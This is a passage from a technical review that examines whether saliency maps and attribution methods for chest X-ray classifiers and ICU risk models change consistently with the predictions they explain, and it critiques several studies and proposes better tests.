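$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{JSD}(p_i, p'_i),\ \text{JSD}(m_i, m'_i)\big)$$

Here $p'_i$ and $m'_i$ belong to the altered copy, and corr is the Pearson correlation across the images. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the Madagascar malnutrition study also used to compare explanations. JSD ranges from 0 to 1, and a fall in a predicted probability from 67% to 2% gives a value of about 0.40. PSC ranges from −1 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a high correlation.

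PSC avoids the main weakness of the stability scores. A display that never changes has a map divergence of 0 for every image, which makes the correlation undefined instead of perfect. But a Pearson correlation ignores scale. If three predictions moved by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and their maps by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the PSC would be 1, although no radiologist would notice the changes in the maps. The divergence also compares values as shares of each map's total, so a map whose values all halve counts as unchanged.

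PSC also doesn't allow for cases where the reasons for a score change but the score doesn't, as in the swap from low saturation to low blood pressure. Suppose fluid drains from around a patient's left lung and collects around the right one. The probability of fluid stays the same and the map should move from left to right, but PSC treats this as a mismatch.

### Flipping the prediction and moving the map

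For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained two common image networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, on CheXpert, a public collection of radiographs from Stanford. The networks learned to recognise five findings: an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The study used 191,229 frontal radiographs, nearly all for training and tuning the networks and only 202 for testing.

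The researchers altered the test images with an optimisation procedure borrowed from adversarial attacks, which look for very small pixel changes that produce a chosen result. In the responsiveness test, they tried to flip the prediction while keeping the heat map the same. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the highlighted areas barely changed. Across the test set, AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the saliency method. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks now ranked nearly all cases in the wrong order.

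The stability test instead tried to move the map towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction the same. AUC stayed at 0.88. The results for DenseNet-121 are below, with map similarity measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Method | Map similarity, prediction flipped | PSC | Map similarity, prediction held | PSC |
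|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × image | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

With all seven methods, the maps changed less when the prediction flipped than when it stayed the same, the reverse of dynamic consistency. The same was true of ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues give the highest PSC as 0.25 for responsiveness and 0.12 for stability, slightly below the highest figures in their tables. The 95% confidence interval for the responsiveness figure runs from 0.12 to 0.38, so small differences between methods mean little. Integrated Gradients also scored 0.25 with DenseNet-121 but 0.04 with ResNet-152, another sign that a result for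 one pairing of method and network may not apply to another. The researchers reached similar conclusions on 7,022 brain MRI scans.

The similarity figures are better evidence than the correlations. In the stability test, the predictions barely varied, so a correlation with them is not very informative. A method whose maps had hardly moved could also have scored near 0. In the responsiveness test, a low PSC means only that the images with the largest flips did not have much larger map changes than the others. Pooling the pairs from both tests would have been more informative. The correlation would then probably have been strongly negative, since the maps changed little in the pairs with large prediction changes and a lot in the pairs with small ones.

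The result for Integrated Gradients is consistent with completeness. A network of this kind typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a fall of 65 percentage points in the probability averages only about 0.0013 percentage points per pixel. Converting the map into shares for PSC then removes the total.

Something similar applies to Grad-CAM. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in many networks the class activation map, Grad-CAM's predecessor, is an exact rearrangement of the score. These networks average each of their final feature maps over the whole image before making a prediction, so that

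$$s = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_j$$

where $s$ is the raw score for a finding, $b$ a constant and $M_j$ the value of the map at location $j$ out of $N$. If the score falls by 4, the average of the map must also fall by 4. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 normally have this design, and for such networks Grad-CAM produces the same map up to a constant factor. It then discards the negative values, and most displays stretch what is left over the full range of colours. Two maps with very different averages can therefore look alike.

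So part of the failure comes from the display, and a fixed scale would correct that part. The map would then fade as the score fell, but a doctor could learn the same thing from the score. Unlike the score, the map also shows location, but in these experiments the highlighted location stayed much the same when the prediction changed.

It is also debatable whether all seven methods should have to meet the same requirement. A plain gradient measures only the model's sensitivity to each pixel, which can stay the same while the score changes.

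### The commercial prototype and the two readers

Zhang and colleagues also tested altered images on a commercial vendor's research prototype, without access to its design. They prepared the images using three networks of their own. The prototype's AUC fell by an average of 8.6% across four findings, while the similarity between its heat maps before and after the images were altered stayed above 0.88.

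This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to the networks the researchers trained, but it is much weaker evidence than the fall from 0.88 to 0.01. With a drop of 8.6%, many predictions may have hardly changed, and for those a doctor should want an unchanged map. The published examples include large changes in the prediction beside nearly identical maps, but the averages don't show how common such cases were.

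To test whether people could see the alterations, the researchers asked two physicians to pick out the altered radiograph in each of 270 pairs of originals and altered versions. Both had first studied another 150 pairs with the answers marked. The one with two years of postdoctoral experience in chest imaging identified 63 (23.3%), and the one with 15 years' experience identified 121 (44.8%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that even experts find the alterations hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

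The lower score, 63 out of 270, does not fit that conclusion. In a forced choice between two images, a reader who saw no difference would get about 135 right, and the count would fall outside 119 to 151 only about one time in 20. The more experienced reader's 121 is inside that range, so it is consistent with guessing, but guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 63.

This reader may have been able to tell the images apart but usually mistook the original for the altered one, which would mean the alterations were visible. Or the readers may have been allowed to leave pairs unanswered, and the researchers counted those pairs as errors, though the paper describes no such option. Without knowing the answer format, it is hard to say how visible the alterations were, and the gap between the readers is weak evidence that experience helps. Neither explanation changes the main result,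 which is that the predictions flipped even though nobody had added or removed any disease.

### Optimised and natural changes

Zhang and colleagues built every pair to break the link between the map and the prediction. A successful search of this kind proves that a failure exists close to a real radiograph, but it doesn't estimate how often failures would occur as a patient's disease progresses. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or change by one step up or down, a 224 by 224 image would have $3^{50176}$ versions, and the procedure needs to find only one that fails.

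Disease also changes a radiograph differently than these alterations did. Worsening pneumonia whitens a connected area of the lung, usually enough for a radiologist to see, and the network learned from changes of this sort. The patient's condition was the same in the altered images, so the flipped prediction was itself the mistake.

Knowing that the link between heat map and prediction can fail is enough for some purposes. A doctor can't treat a sensible-looking map as proof that the score beside it is sound, and a hospital worried about tampering has to plan for the worst case. But someone choosing a method for ordinary use needs to know how it responds to ordinary changes, and results from optimised images can be a poor guide to that.

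Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, measured both. They altered images to distort the map while keeping the predicted class, and separately reduced the contrast, added speckle noise or compressed the files. Their fullest comparison uses photographs of skin lesions. With the four networks below, reducing the contrast lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so most predictions should have stayed the same and most maps should have too. These are the average map similarities (SSIM) for two methods:

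| Network | Grad-CAM++, optimised | Grad-CAM++, lower contrast | SmoothGrad, optimised | SmoothGrad, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| VGG16 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

SmoothGrad was more stable than Grad-CAM++ with every network on optimised images, but Grad-CAM++ was more stable with three of the four on images with lower contrast. A hospital that chose SmoothGrad because of the optimised test would usually have picked the less stable method for low-contrast images. The comparison isn't exact, because Repetto and colleagues ran the optimised test on 100 images per method and the natural one on the whole test set. On children's chest X-rays, SmoothGrad was again more stable than Grad-CAM++ under optimised changes.

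The results for compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret. They cut accuracy on the skin images from above 90% to between 72% and 83%, so some of the maps may have changed because the predictions did. Testing dynamic consistency requires comparing the images whose prediction changed with the rest, but the published averages combine the two groups.

Moving a model to another hospital is a larger natural change. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health, then applied both models to radiographs from Stanford and Hanoi. They summarised each map by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. A value of 1 means attribution was no more concentrated in the chest than in the background.

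DenseNet-121's maps changed after the move. When the model reported a finding, its maps were less concentrated on the chest than at the original hospital for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. However, a map's concentration was a poor indicator of whether the model was right. Its AUC for separating DenseNet-121's correct positive calls from its false alarms was 0.484 at the original hospital and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing. In Hanoi it reached 0.618, but the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold did better there, at 0.685. Adding the map to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011.

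These results come from different patients in different places, so they cannot show whether one patient's map follows that patient's score. The summary is also coarse, because its value would stay the same if a map moved from the left lung to the right. Still, the results suggest that a doctor should not read a change in a map as a warning that the score has become less reliable.

The link between a saliency map and the prediction can be weak even when nobody alters the image to break it. One way to check is to cover each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, record how much the model's score changes, and compare those changes with the saliency map. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites low but positive rank correlations of 0.209 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.170 for a ResNet-50 with gradient-weighted maps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), which uses the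 same kind of grid, counts its chest X-ray classifiers as passing, whereas every vision-language model it examined failed at least one of its three tests.

### What a test on follow-up images would need

A direct test would take two radiographs of the same patient, days or weeks apart, and compare the change in the map with the change in the prediction. Radiologists would have to record how each finding had changed and where. *CheXTemporal* (2026) provides such data, labelling a named finding in each pair of earlier and later radiographs as improved, stable, worse, new or resolved. It includes 286 worsening and 509 stable examples. The worsening examples could be used to estimate how often the map fails to follow a rising prediction, which PSC on optimised images cannot do. If the prediction rose in all 286 and the map failed to follow in 10% of them, the margin of error on that failure rate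 would be about ±3.5 percentage points.

The radiologists' labels alone would not be enough, because the map should follow the model's prediction, not the disease. If a pneumonia worsens and the network misses it, an unchanged map is correct. Researchers would have to sort the pairs by how the prediction changed, then use the labels to find exceptions, such as fluid that clears on one side and appears on the other.

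They would also need to know how much a heat map changes when the patient's condition has not. Patients stand and breathe slightly differently for each radiograph, so even a perfect map shifts with the position of the lungs. Software would first have to align the two images. Repeat radiographs taken minutes apart would then give the background variation, much as repeated runs did for the attribution of lactate. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends a related check for mammograms, comparing heat maps at different radiation doses and after a rotation.

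Synthetic disease could fill some of the gap, because researchers know exactly what they added. *RoentMod* adds realistic disease to a normal radiograph and measures how far a model's predictions move. It then uses saliency maps to check whether the added disease caused the movement, but this assumes that the maps follow the prediction, which is what needs testing. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) handles this more carefully by editing an area that experts have marked and keeping only the cases in which the edit drives the model's answer. The researchers therefore know where a faithful map should point before they judge one.

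The closest studies of real follow-up images did not test whether heat maps follow the prediction. *COVID-19 detection and disease progression visualization* shows Grad-CAM maps for one intensive-care patient on days 3, 7 and 9 and describes them as showing increasing inflammation, but it does not compare them with the change in the model's score. *Deep learning in chest radiography* had 150 pairs of baseline and follow-up radiographs, enough for a small test. It measured how well the model detected changes in the findings, with an AUC of 0.925 for an enlarged heart outline, but it displayed the heat maps without measuring them. *TRACE* (2026) introduces a model that reports whether a finding has worsened and marks where. The model describes the change between two images but does not explain why a classifier's score rose.

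A case from lung CT shows why such a test needs the model's predictions as well as the radiologists' labels. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk, describes a patient with a nodule at the edge of the lung. In two consecutive screening rounds, the nodule received negligible attribution and the model left it out of its risk assessment. A comparison with the radiologists' labels alone would have wrongly suggested that the explanation had failed to pick up the nodule, when the model itself had missed it.

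## Intensive care: comparing explanations five minutes apart

An intensive-care monitor can score the same patient every five minutes, so its successive explanations are much easier to compare than those of radiographs taken days apart. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) compared successive explanations from 14 methods for a model that predicts circulatory failure. They found fault with 12 of the methods, mostly because the explanations changed abruptly or left out the patient's earlier history. They recommend the other two, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, which learn a mask over the patient's record.

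### The model and its data

The data come from HiRID, a public collection of more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions in Bern. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) used it to define a set of standard prediction tasks in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*. One task is to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient who is not in circulatory failure will enter it within the next 12 hours. Circulatory failure means a lactate level above 2 mmol/l and either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or any dose of a drug that supports the circulation. In the version that Yadav and Subbian used, each record has 231 features and up to 2,016 five-minute steps, or seven days.

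Bedside monitors record most vital signs every two minutes, but laboratory results arrive hours apart. Yèche and colleagues fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward, and they record drugs only as present or absent. Most of the record therefore stays the same from one step to the next, with occasional jumps.

Yadav and Subbian used a small version of CrossFormer, a neural network for time series. They made it causal, meaning each prediction should depend only on current and earlier measurements. Its AUC was 0.972, compared with 0.903 for a standard transformer. Its area under the precision–recall curve, a stricter measure when few cases are positive, was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for the transformer. That is a very large gain on a task where the best of the seven models Yèche and colleagues tested reached 0.39.

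### What the maps looked like

Nine of the 14 methods, including Integrated Gradients, produce a separate map for every prediction. For one seven-day stay, that makes 2,016 maps with 465,696 cells each, or about 939 million numbers. Yadav and Subbian chose two patients and examined one pair of adjacent steps for each, about 17 hours into patient A's record and nearly four days into patient B's. Both patients were in circulatory failure at the time. The researchers expected little to change in five minutes, especially in a patient already in failure, so they expected each pair of maps to look alike.

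The maps differed sharply. Yadav and Subbian add that it is unclear how to combine them into one picture of the patient's course, for example by averaging or using a rolling window.

They also report several faults in what the maps highlighted. Methods based on gradients or SHAP gave nearly all the weight to the latest time step. Some methods that hide or shuffle inputs gave weight to measurements taken after the prediction, and some of their maps resembled random noise. FIT scores a measurement by how far it shifts the model's predictions, and its scores jumped abruptly over time. The weights from RETAIN, a model with built-in attention, changed more gradually, but the large ones appeared only after the failure had begun.

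### Without the predicted risk

Yadav and Subbian do not report the predicted risk at any of the paired steps. This is the most serious gap, because without it nobody can tell whether the explanation changed along with the prediction. A sharply different map would have been correct if the risk had jumped. It might have been correct even if the risk had not jumped, as in the swap from low saturation to low blood pressure.

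The choice of steps makes the maps harder to interpret. The task is to predict failure before it starts, so Yèche and colleagues assign no label while a patient is in failure. A model trained on those labels never learns what to predict during failure. Its output at those times could vary for no clinical reason, and a faithful explanation would vary with it.

Some of the difference may also come from how the maps line up. Suppose a model relies only on the latest lactate and blood pressure, with attributions of 0.2 and 0.1. At step 199 both attributions are in column 199, and at step 200 both are in column 200. A cell-by-cell comparison gives a total change of 0.6, although neither the risk nor the reasons for it have changed. Adding up each feature's attributions over time before comparing gives a change of zero. Misalignment probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a shift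 of one column in 2,016 would be hard to see. But Yadav and Subbian compared the maps by eye and didn't measure the difference, so its size is unknown.

Repeat-run variation is another possible cause, because GradientSHAP and feature permutation both rely on random draws. The study reports no repeat runs.

Two patients are also too few to rank 14 methods, though they are enough to show developers that a problem can occur. Even if the researchers had picked the two at random and found the fault in both, the true share of patients affected could be as low as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. Instead, they chose patients with a complete seven-day record and more than one period of failure. Such stays are unusual, since the median stay in HiRID is just under one day. For six of the nine methods, the published figures show only patient A. Yadav and Subbian describe the evaluation as qualitative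 and intend it to help developers debug models, not to guide care at the bedside.

### How much can change in five minutes

Organ failure often develops over hours, so it is reasonable to expect explanations to change smoothly with the patient's condition. This expectation is close to the request by Tonekaboni and colleagues that explanations should change only for clinically relevant reasons. But the model's input is the patient's record, which can change abruptly even when the patient's condition does not.

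Suppose a patient's lactate rises steadily from 1.8 to 4.0 mmol/l over the four hours between two blood tests. Forward-filling repeats 1.8 until the new result arrives, so the whole rise appears in one five-minute step. An explanation that changed gradually would be closer to the patient's actual course but would misrepresent the data the model received.

Treatment can have the same effect. When a nurse starts noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, its entry in the record switches from absent to present. The drug is also part of the definition of circulatory failure, so it makes sense for a model's prediction to change at once. Patients can also deteriorate within five minutes, for example from a sudden bleed or an abnormal heart rhythm. Yadav and Subbian do not report whether a new result or a change of treatment fell between their paired steps. Both are particularly likely during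 circulatory failure, when staff are adjusting drugs and repeating blood tests.

### When the latest step gets all the weight

Yadav and Subbian argue that a map with almost nothing in its earlier columns cannot show how a failure developed. That is a fair complaint from someone studying the disease, but the map may still describe the model accurately.

The benchmark gives some reason to think so. Yèche and colleagues trained a model built from decision trees on the current values alone, and it predicted circulatory failure better than every neural network that had access to the full history. Adding summaries of the patient's history did not improve the tree model. Two of the neural networks also lost no accuracy on this task when the researchers shortened the history available to them. CrossFormer was much more accurate than any of these models, so it may use the history in ways they did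 not. Rerunning it without the earlier steps would show whether it does.

Forward-filling also carries old measurements into the latest time step. If lactate was last tested three hours ago, that result still appears in the latest column, so a map that highlights only that column may be highlighting a three-hour-old measurement.

Repeated values could also explain the noisy maps. A lactate result carried forward for four hours fills 48 five-minute cells. Hiding one of them leaves 47 copies, so the prediction may hardly change. If every cell has almost no effect and the display stretches these small effects over the full colour range, tiny numerical errors can look like a pattern.

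Temporal Integrated Gradients is designed to weight only the latest step. In *Time Interpret*, the software library that supplied several of the 14 methods, it keeps all earlier measurements fixed and moves only the most recent ones from the baseline to their actual values (Enguehard, 2023). Its attributions therefore account for the latest step's effect on the score, not for the whole score. Yadav and Subbian found that these attributions concentrated on one or two features and changed little over time, so the maps did not show what had triggered the failure.

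### Measurements from the future

A causal model's prediction at step 200 cannot depend on a measurement from step 201, so hiding that measurement should not change the prediction, and the measurement's attribution should be zero. Yadav and Subbian treat weight on future measurements as a common weakness of methods that hide or shuffle inputs, but these methods should easily avoid it if the model is really causal.

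One possible reason they did not is that occlusion hides a block of neighbouring cells and gives them all the same score, so a block that spans the prediction time would spread weight onto later steps. Rounding errors could also add faint weight anywhere.

A more worrying possibility is that the model was not fully causal. CrossFormer groups neighbouring time steps into segments. If the restriction on future information applied only between segments, a prediction could still use later measurements from its own segment. That would put weight on future steps and could also explain part of the unusually high accuracy. This is only a conjecture, but it is easy to check by changing the measurements after step 200, rerunning the model and seeing whether the prediction at step 200 changes.

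### Jumps in FIT and late weights in RETAIN

Yadav and Subbian suggest that FIT jumps because it assesses each time step in isolation, which may exaggerate brief disturbances. This is plausible, but a method that detects shifts in the prediction should jump when a new laboratory result causes one, so the jumps are a fault only if the prediction was steady.

RETAIN is a separate prediction model, so its attention weights describe how it reached its own predictions, not how CrossFormer reached its. Yadav and Subbian do not report how accurate RETAIN was on this task. They point out that its designers built it for a series of separate hospital visits, not for continuous measurements from a single stay.

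In patient A's record, RETAIN gave nearly every feature a high weight once failure had begun. The researchers regard this as a violation of causality, which it would be if the weights were meant to explain a prediction made before the failure. But the study shows a single RETAIN map for the whole stay, and weight on the failure period is reasonable for predictions made during it.

Two papers give better reasons to distrust attention weights. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) cites evidence that the weights can change substantially without affecting a model's predictions. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian compared a thousand variants of a clinical model and found that the attention scores for individual patients were inconsistent across variants.

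### How DynaMask and ExtremalMask learn a mask

DynaMask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced, looks for a small part of the record that is enough to reproduce the model's predictions. It gives each feature $i$ at each step $t$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, then alters the record accordingly:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the measurement $x_{t,i}$. A value of 0 replaces it with $\mu_{t,i}$, the average of the same feature over nearby steps. The method runs the model on the altered record and adjusts the mask to minimise

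$$\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the predictions have moved, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ pushes the mask to keep only a chosen fraction of the record. The last term penalises jumps in the mask from one step to the next. The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of these two penalties. Crabbé and van der Schaar make the jump penalty optional and describe it as either a prior belief or a user preference.

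To see what the penalty does, suppose two masks for one feature over four steps are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both keep half the measurements, so $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the same, but the jumps add up to 3 in the first mask and 1 in the second. DynaMask will select the second, smoother mask unless the first reduces the prediction error by more than $2\lambda_c$. With a large enough $\lambda_c$, it will select the smoother mask even if that mask reproduces the predictions less well.

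ExtremalMask replaces the local average with values that a second neural network learns. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, introduced it because a local average can miss patterns that repeat over a long period. It trains the mask and the second network, written NN, together to minimise

$$\lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\mathrm{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

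The first term keeps the mask small. The second pushes the replacement values towards zero, which is the average over all patients in the standardised data. Without this term, the network could copy the original record. The third keeps the predictions $f(\tilde{x})$ on the altered record close to the original predictions.

### Why the masks looked smoother

Yadav and Subbian found that both masks varied much less over time than the other explanations, and that the masks' scores rose as failure approached. With its jump penalty switched on, DynaMask is optimised partly for smoothness, so it would pass a smoothness test whether or not it was faithful. Yadav and Subbian report optimising their masks for smoothness but do not give the strength of the penalty.

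This objection does not apply to ExtremalMask in the same way. Yadav and Subbian say that mask methods in general constrain temporal continuity, but Enguehard's formula does not penalize jumps. The smoothness of ExtremalMask's explanations could therefore reflect how the model actually used the data.

It could also come from an uneven comparison. The study produced one mask for each patient's entire stay, so neither mask method produced separate explanations for step 199 and step 200. Smoothness across the columns of one map is not the same as agreement between two maps. A like-for-like test was possible, because Enguehard's library can return a separate map for each time step with DynaMask, ExtremalMask, FIT and RETAIN.

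Using one mask for the whole stay also weakens the finding that scores rose before failure. A measurement taken an hour before onset can influence every later prediction, including those made during the failure. Because the mask has to reproduce all of these predictions, a high score for that measurement does not show which of them depended on it. A mask computed from only the record up to that point, which is all a doctor would have had, might have been different. DynaMask's average can also include later values, and Enguehard's main version of ExtremalMask processes the record in both directions. On data from another hospital, a forward-only version did slightly better.

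DynaMask's scores can even be smooth because the method has missed an important measurement. If a patient's lactate stays at 4 mmol/l for six hours, the average of nearby values is also 4. Replacing the measurement with that average changes nothing, so its score falls towards zero, even though the high lactate may be the main reason for the patient's risk. Enguehard found that replacing measurements with the average over all patients gave better results than DynaMask, and suggested that this was because many clinical measurements vary little over time.

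*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, a 2024 paper, warns that ExtremalMask's learned replacements may not resemble real patient data, which would make the model's response to them hard to interpret. Enguehard acknowledges that a mask shows only that a feature mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk, so a drug that was protecting the patient could look the same as a falling blood pressure.

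It is also unclear how much a mask would change if someone trained it again. A follow-up paper, *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), criticises existing methods for producing a single fixed map without accounting for uncertainty. It proposes prioritising measurements with high attribution and low uncertainty.

### Filtering attributions for smoothness

Developers can also smooth explanations afterwards. In *GARLIC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest this for a model that predicts death or sepsis in intensive care. The model fills gaps in the record, passes information between related signals and combines the results with attention. It then traces its learned weights backwards to give each measurement an importance score.

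The scores do identify informative measurements. In one set of intensive-care stays, a model trained on the full record predicted death with an AUC of 0.864. The AUC was 0.856 after retraining on the highest-scoring half of the measurements and 0.711 after retraining on the other half. Retraining tests whether those measurements contain useful information, but the original model may have used them differently.

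Wang and colleagues also plot the predicted risk over time beside the importance scores, a comparison that would have answered the main question about the HiRID maps. They calculated the risk curve by running the model on longer and longer portions of the record. But each patient has only one set of importance scores, so the plots do not show how the explanation would have changed from one prediction to the next.

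One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a patient who did not develop sepsis. Around hour 21, the model gave high importance to heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate, although all were stable. They say it is "unclear why these particular timepoints are highlighted" when similar ones are not, and suggest the cause could be noise in the attributions or a statistical pattern without clinical meaning. They also argue that highlighting stable values is reasonable because they are evidence against sepsis. This may explain why stable values receive some weight, but not why those at hour 21 receive more than the rest.

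One remedy they propose is to put smoothness constraints on the attention weights, which would reduce isolated spikes like this one. They have not tested this, and they warn that it could hide brief but clinically important changes and is unsuitable for measurements taken only occasionally.

A simple filter that averages the last three explanations can delay or understate a real change. Suppose the attribution of blood pressure jumps from 0 to 0.3 because the pressure has collapsed. With a new prediction every five minutes, the display would show 0.1, then 0.2, and reach 0.3 only after ten minutes. If the collapse lasted for a single step, the display would never show more than 0.1.

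It also matters where developers apply the constraint. If they apply it during training, the model may rely less on isolated measurements, and its smoother explanations could be faithful. If they smooth only the displayed scores, the model still relies on hour 21 as much as before, and the display hides that reliance from developers who would want to investigate it.

### A test that takes events into account

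A better test would start with many patients who are not yet in failure, so that the model is making the prediction it learned to make. For each pair of adjacent steps, researchers would record the change in predicted risk and any event in between, such as a new laboratory result or the start of a drug. What the explanation should do depends on both:

| Event in the record | Predicted risk | What the explanation should do |
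|---|---|---|
| None | Steady | Stay within repeat-run variation, unless vital signs have shifted in ways that offset each other |
| None | Changes | Point to the vital signs that moved |
| New result or drug | Changes | Change mainly for the new input and any inputs that interact with it |
| New result or drug | Steady | Stay the same if the model ignores the event, and change if one reason has replaced another |

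The last row needs an extra check. Researchers could put the old lactate value back into the later record and rerun the model. If the predicted risk falls from 40% to 30%, the new result had raised the risk and another change must have offset the increase, so the explanation should have changed. If the predicted risk stays at 40%, the new result probably had no effect on the prediction.

Every method would have to explain each prediction separately, using only the record up to that point. Researchers would run each explanation several times to measure how much it varies between runs, and add up each feature's attributions over time so that the sliding window did not count as a change. Taking one pair per patient would keep the observations independent. If a row of the table covered 500 patients and 10% of them had a fault, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. The HiRID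 test set has 5,069 stays, but pairs with both a new event and a large change in risk may be scarce.

The test should also include a constant explanation and a heavily smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Both should do well when nothing has happened and badly when a new result changes the risk. If DynaMask showed the same pattern, its smoothness would come from the penalty, not the model.

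## Explaining the change in risk directly

A monitoring system can explain the change in risk itself instead of comparing two explanations. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, give the example of two patients with a 50% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first patient's risk has fallen from 90% and they are recovering, while the second's has risen from 10% and they may be in serious trouble. An explanation of the 50% alone compares both patients with the same baseline, so it might list fever and low blood pressure for both. But their doctors want to know what lowered the first patient's risk by 40 points and what raised the second's by 40.

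The obvious baseline for explaining a change in risk is the patient's earlier record. In the two-input hospital model, a patient with low saturation whose blood pressure also falls goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Subtracting the two ordinary explanations attributes 0.1 of the 0.5 rise in risk to saturation, although saturation did not change. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only blood pressure differs, so it gets the whole 0.5 and saturation gets zero. For a patient who goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the attributions are −0.4 for saturation and 0.4 for blood pressure. The risk is the same before and after, but the attributions show that one problem resolved and another appeared.

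### New results since the doctor's last visit

*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to explain the rise in risk directly. Hundreds of new results may have arrived since a doctor last saw a patient, and the researchers wanted to pick out the few that accounted for an alert.

Their main method, temporal integrated gradients, builds its baseline by forward-filling. Suppose the doctor visited at 1:30 pm, and the patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm. The baseline record would be 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1, as if the temperature had not changed since the visit. The method moves from that record to the real one and averages the gradients along the way, as ordinary Integrated Gradients does.

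The baseline record keeps every new test but replaces its result with the old one. This matters because frequent testing can itself raise the predicted risk, since doctors order more tests when they are worried. By completeness, the attributions add up to the current predicted risk minus the risk the model would have predicted if every new test had repeated the old result. Suppose the predicted risk was 20% at the visit, is now 40%, and would be 25% with the old results repeated. The attributions then explain 15 points of the 20-point increase. The other five come from the extra tests and the passage of time.

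Hardt and colleagues also tried a simpler method that attributes each step's change in risk to the one result that arrived at that step. These attributions add up to the total rise in risk, but they are noisy. The researchers reduced the noise by training the model to make smoother predictions.

The comparison used a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III records. The model issued an alert if a patient's risk had grown by at least half since the twelfth hour after admission and had reached at least 20%. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated more than 800 results from 40 alerts. They had the patient's chart up to the twelfth hour and judged how likely each later result was to mean the patient had got worse. A result counted as correct if they answered "very likely" or "extremely likely".

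| Method | Share of top three results rated correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |
| Plain gradients, recent results only | 0.31 | 0.23–0.39 |
| Attention weights, recent results only | 0.33 | 0.23–0.43 |
| Change in risk at each step, smoothed | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Odds ratios, recent results only | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |

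The odds ratio measures how strongly a range of values is associated with death across the whole dataset. It doesn't use the prediction model, yet it came within 0.05 of the best method. The ratings therefore measure plausibility and can't show whether an explanation reflects what the model used. The alerts also came from a separate model, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not be faithful to it.

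One case shows why the patient's own baseline is useful. In a patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 mmHg and a mean pressure of 74 mmHg. Neither pressure would necessarily have called for emergency treatment, but the diastolic pressure had been 72 and the mean 95 for several hours, and the raters accepted all three results as evidence of deterioration. An odds-ratio method selected a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%, of which the raters accepted only the first two.

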